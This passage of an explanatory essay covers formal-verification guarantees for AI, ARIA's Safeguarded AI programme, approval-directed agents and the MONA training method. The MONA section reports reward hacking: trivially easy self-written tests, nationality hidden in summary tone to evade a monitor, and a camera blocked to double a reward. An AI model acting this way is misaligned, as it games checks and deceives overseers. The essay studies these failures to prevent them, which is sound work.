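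The guarantee can take account of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that it proves safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the guarantee for a 41-step plan is only 66%. A 99% guarantee would require an error rate of about one in 4,000 per step.

### Is any model of the open world good enough?

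Critics doubt that anyone can build a sufficiently accurate world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to derive strong guarantees. Biology is particularly hard to model. To prove that a new molecule won't harm anyone, a verifier would need a model of the human body, and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes such a model as far beyond the state of the art.

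Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This helps only if the estimate of the uncertainty is right, and people tend to underestimate what they haven't thought of. They also argue that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because other people can then examine them.

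Another, less convincing reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. A person can cross a crowded station by watching and adjusting, without being able to predict where anyone will walk. An AI system could carry out a plan the same way, even if nobody could write a model that proves in advance where it will end up.

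The strongest reply is that a world model needs only as much detail as its specification requires. Engineers already build adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and some robots. A model of the water tank needs the maximum flow rate and the valve delay, but not a theory of fluids. A payment service can model its accounts without modeling the supplier's motives. This approach works where someone controls what can enter the system, but it doesn't help a general office assistant that may receive email from anyone.

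### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, has become narrower. It is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

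In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

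Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. In her *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026), Ammann acknowledges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents, and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

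ARIA changed direction partly because of faster AI progress, so the change doesn't show that the original plan was impossible. But ARIA has chosen the domain where world models are easiest to get right, since a program's "world" is largely other code.

### What cheap proofs change

Writing proofs used to be the most laborious part of verifying software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but the effort needed for proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. In 2026, AI can write machine-checked proofs that would once have taken specialists months or years, so verifying ordinary business software is becoming realistic.

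Formal proofs could make some forecasts as reliable as inspection. A proof about the accounting system's code could establish that marking invoice 4711 as paid changes nothing else. If a database trigger also sends a notification, the proof fails and someone finds the trigger before the agent runs. Proofs are also harder to game than tests. As Dalrymple explains in ARIA's interview, a proof checker accepts a proof only if the claim holds in every case, whereas an agent can write code that passes only the cases in a test.

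But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions true. Suppose an AI system proves that a payment routine always leaves at least €1,000 in an account, provided nobody else uses it. Even though the proof is valid, a colleague's card payment can leave only €700. The specification can also be wrong, for example if it sets no limit on payments to new suppliers. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. As with an approved outcome, the agent that has to meet a specification shouldn't be the one that writes it.

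### Judging actions by foresight

An overseer can also use foresight to judge actions, rather than approving a result and letting the agent choose how to reach it. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed **approval-directed agents**. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer still considers consequences, but the agent doesn't pursue them for their own sake.

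Christiano preferred approval-directed agents because a small mistake in a goal can set an agent against its user. An agent whose goal is "invoice 4711 is marked as paid" gains from changing the record without paying and hiding the change. An approval-directed agent would expect the manager to rate both actions badly. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* gives a similar example, in which the agent doesn't lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to. However, an approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to the overseer, so it can't use a good plan the overseer wouldn't recognize as good.

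Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens later. MONA leaves out those later rewards and adds the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

An agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. It gains nothing in training from an early step that secretly makes a later reward easier to get.

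The MONA paper tests its method in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made poor code look good. Trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on separate, high-quality ones.

In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It praised a Welsh teacher's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that an English teacher with the same finances had "very little disposable income". A monitor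 that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the model was trained with MONA, nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third was a gridworld in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

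A variation on the loan experiment matters most for forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the decision-maker use the agent's summary, and based approval on the resulting decision rather than on an overseer model's opinion of the summary. The hidden signals came back, even though this way of judging summaries seems better informed. The agent had learned to write summaries that got the right result from the copy, whether or not an overseer would have approved of how they worked.

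MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The agent can still try to mislead the overseer about its current action. Apart from the gridworld, the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on tasks with only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because it can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake.

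Their argument applies most strongly to training. A check that only blocks bad results gives an agent less reason to look for loopholes than a reward for good results does, as long as nobody trains the agent to pass the check. But the argument also points to a tension in authorizing outcomes. Letting the agent choose the route is useful because it may find one the principal hadn't thought of, but those are the routes whose side effects the principal is least able to judge.
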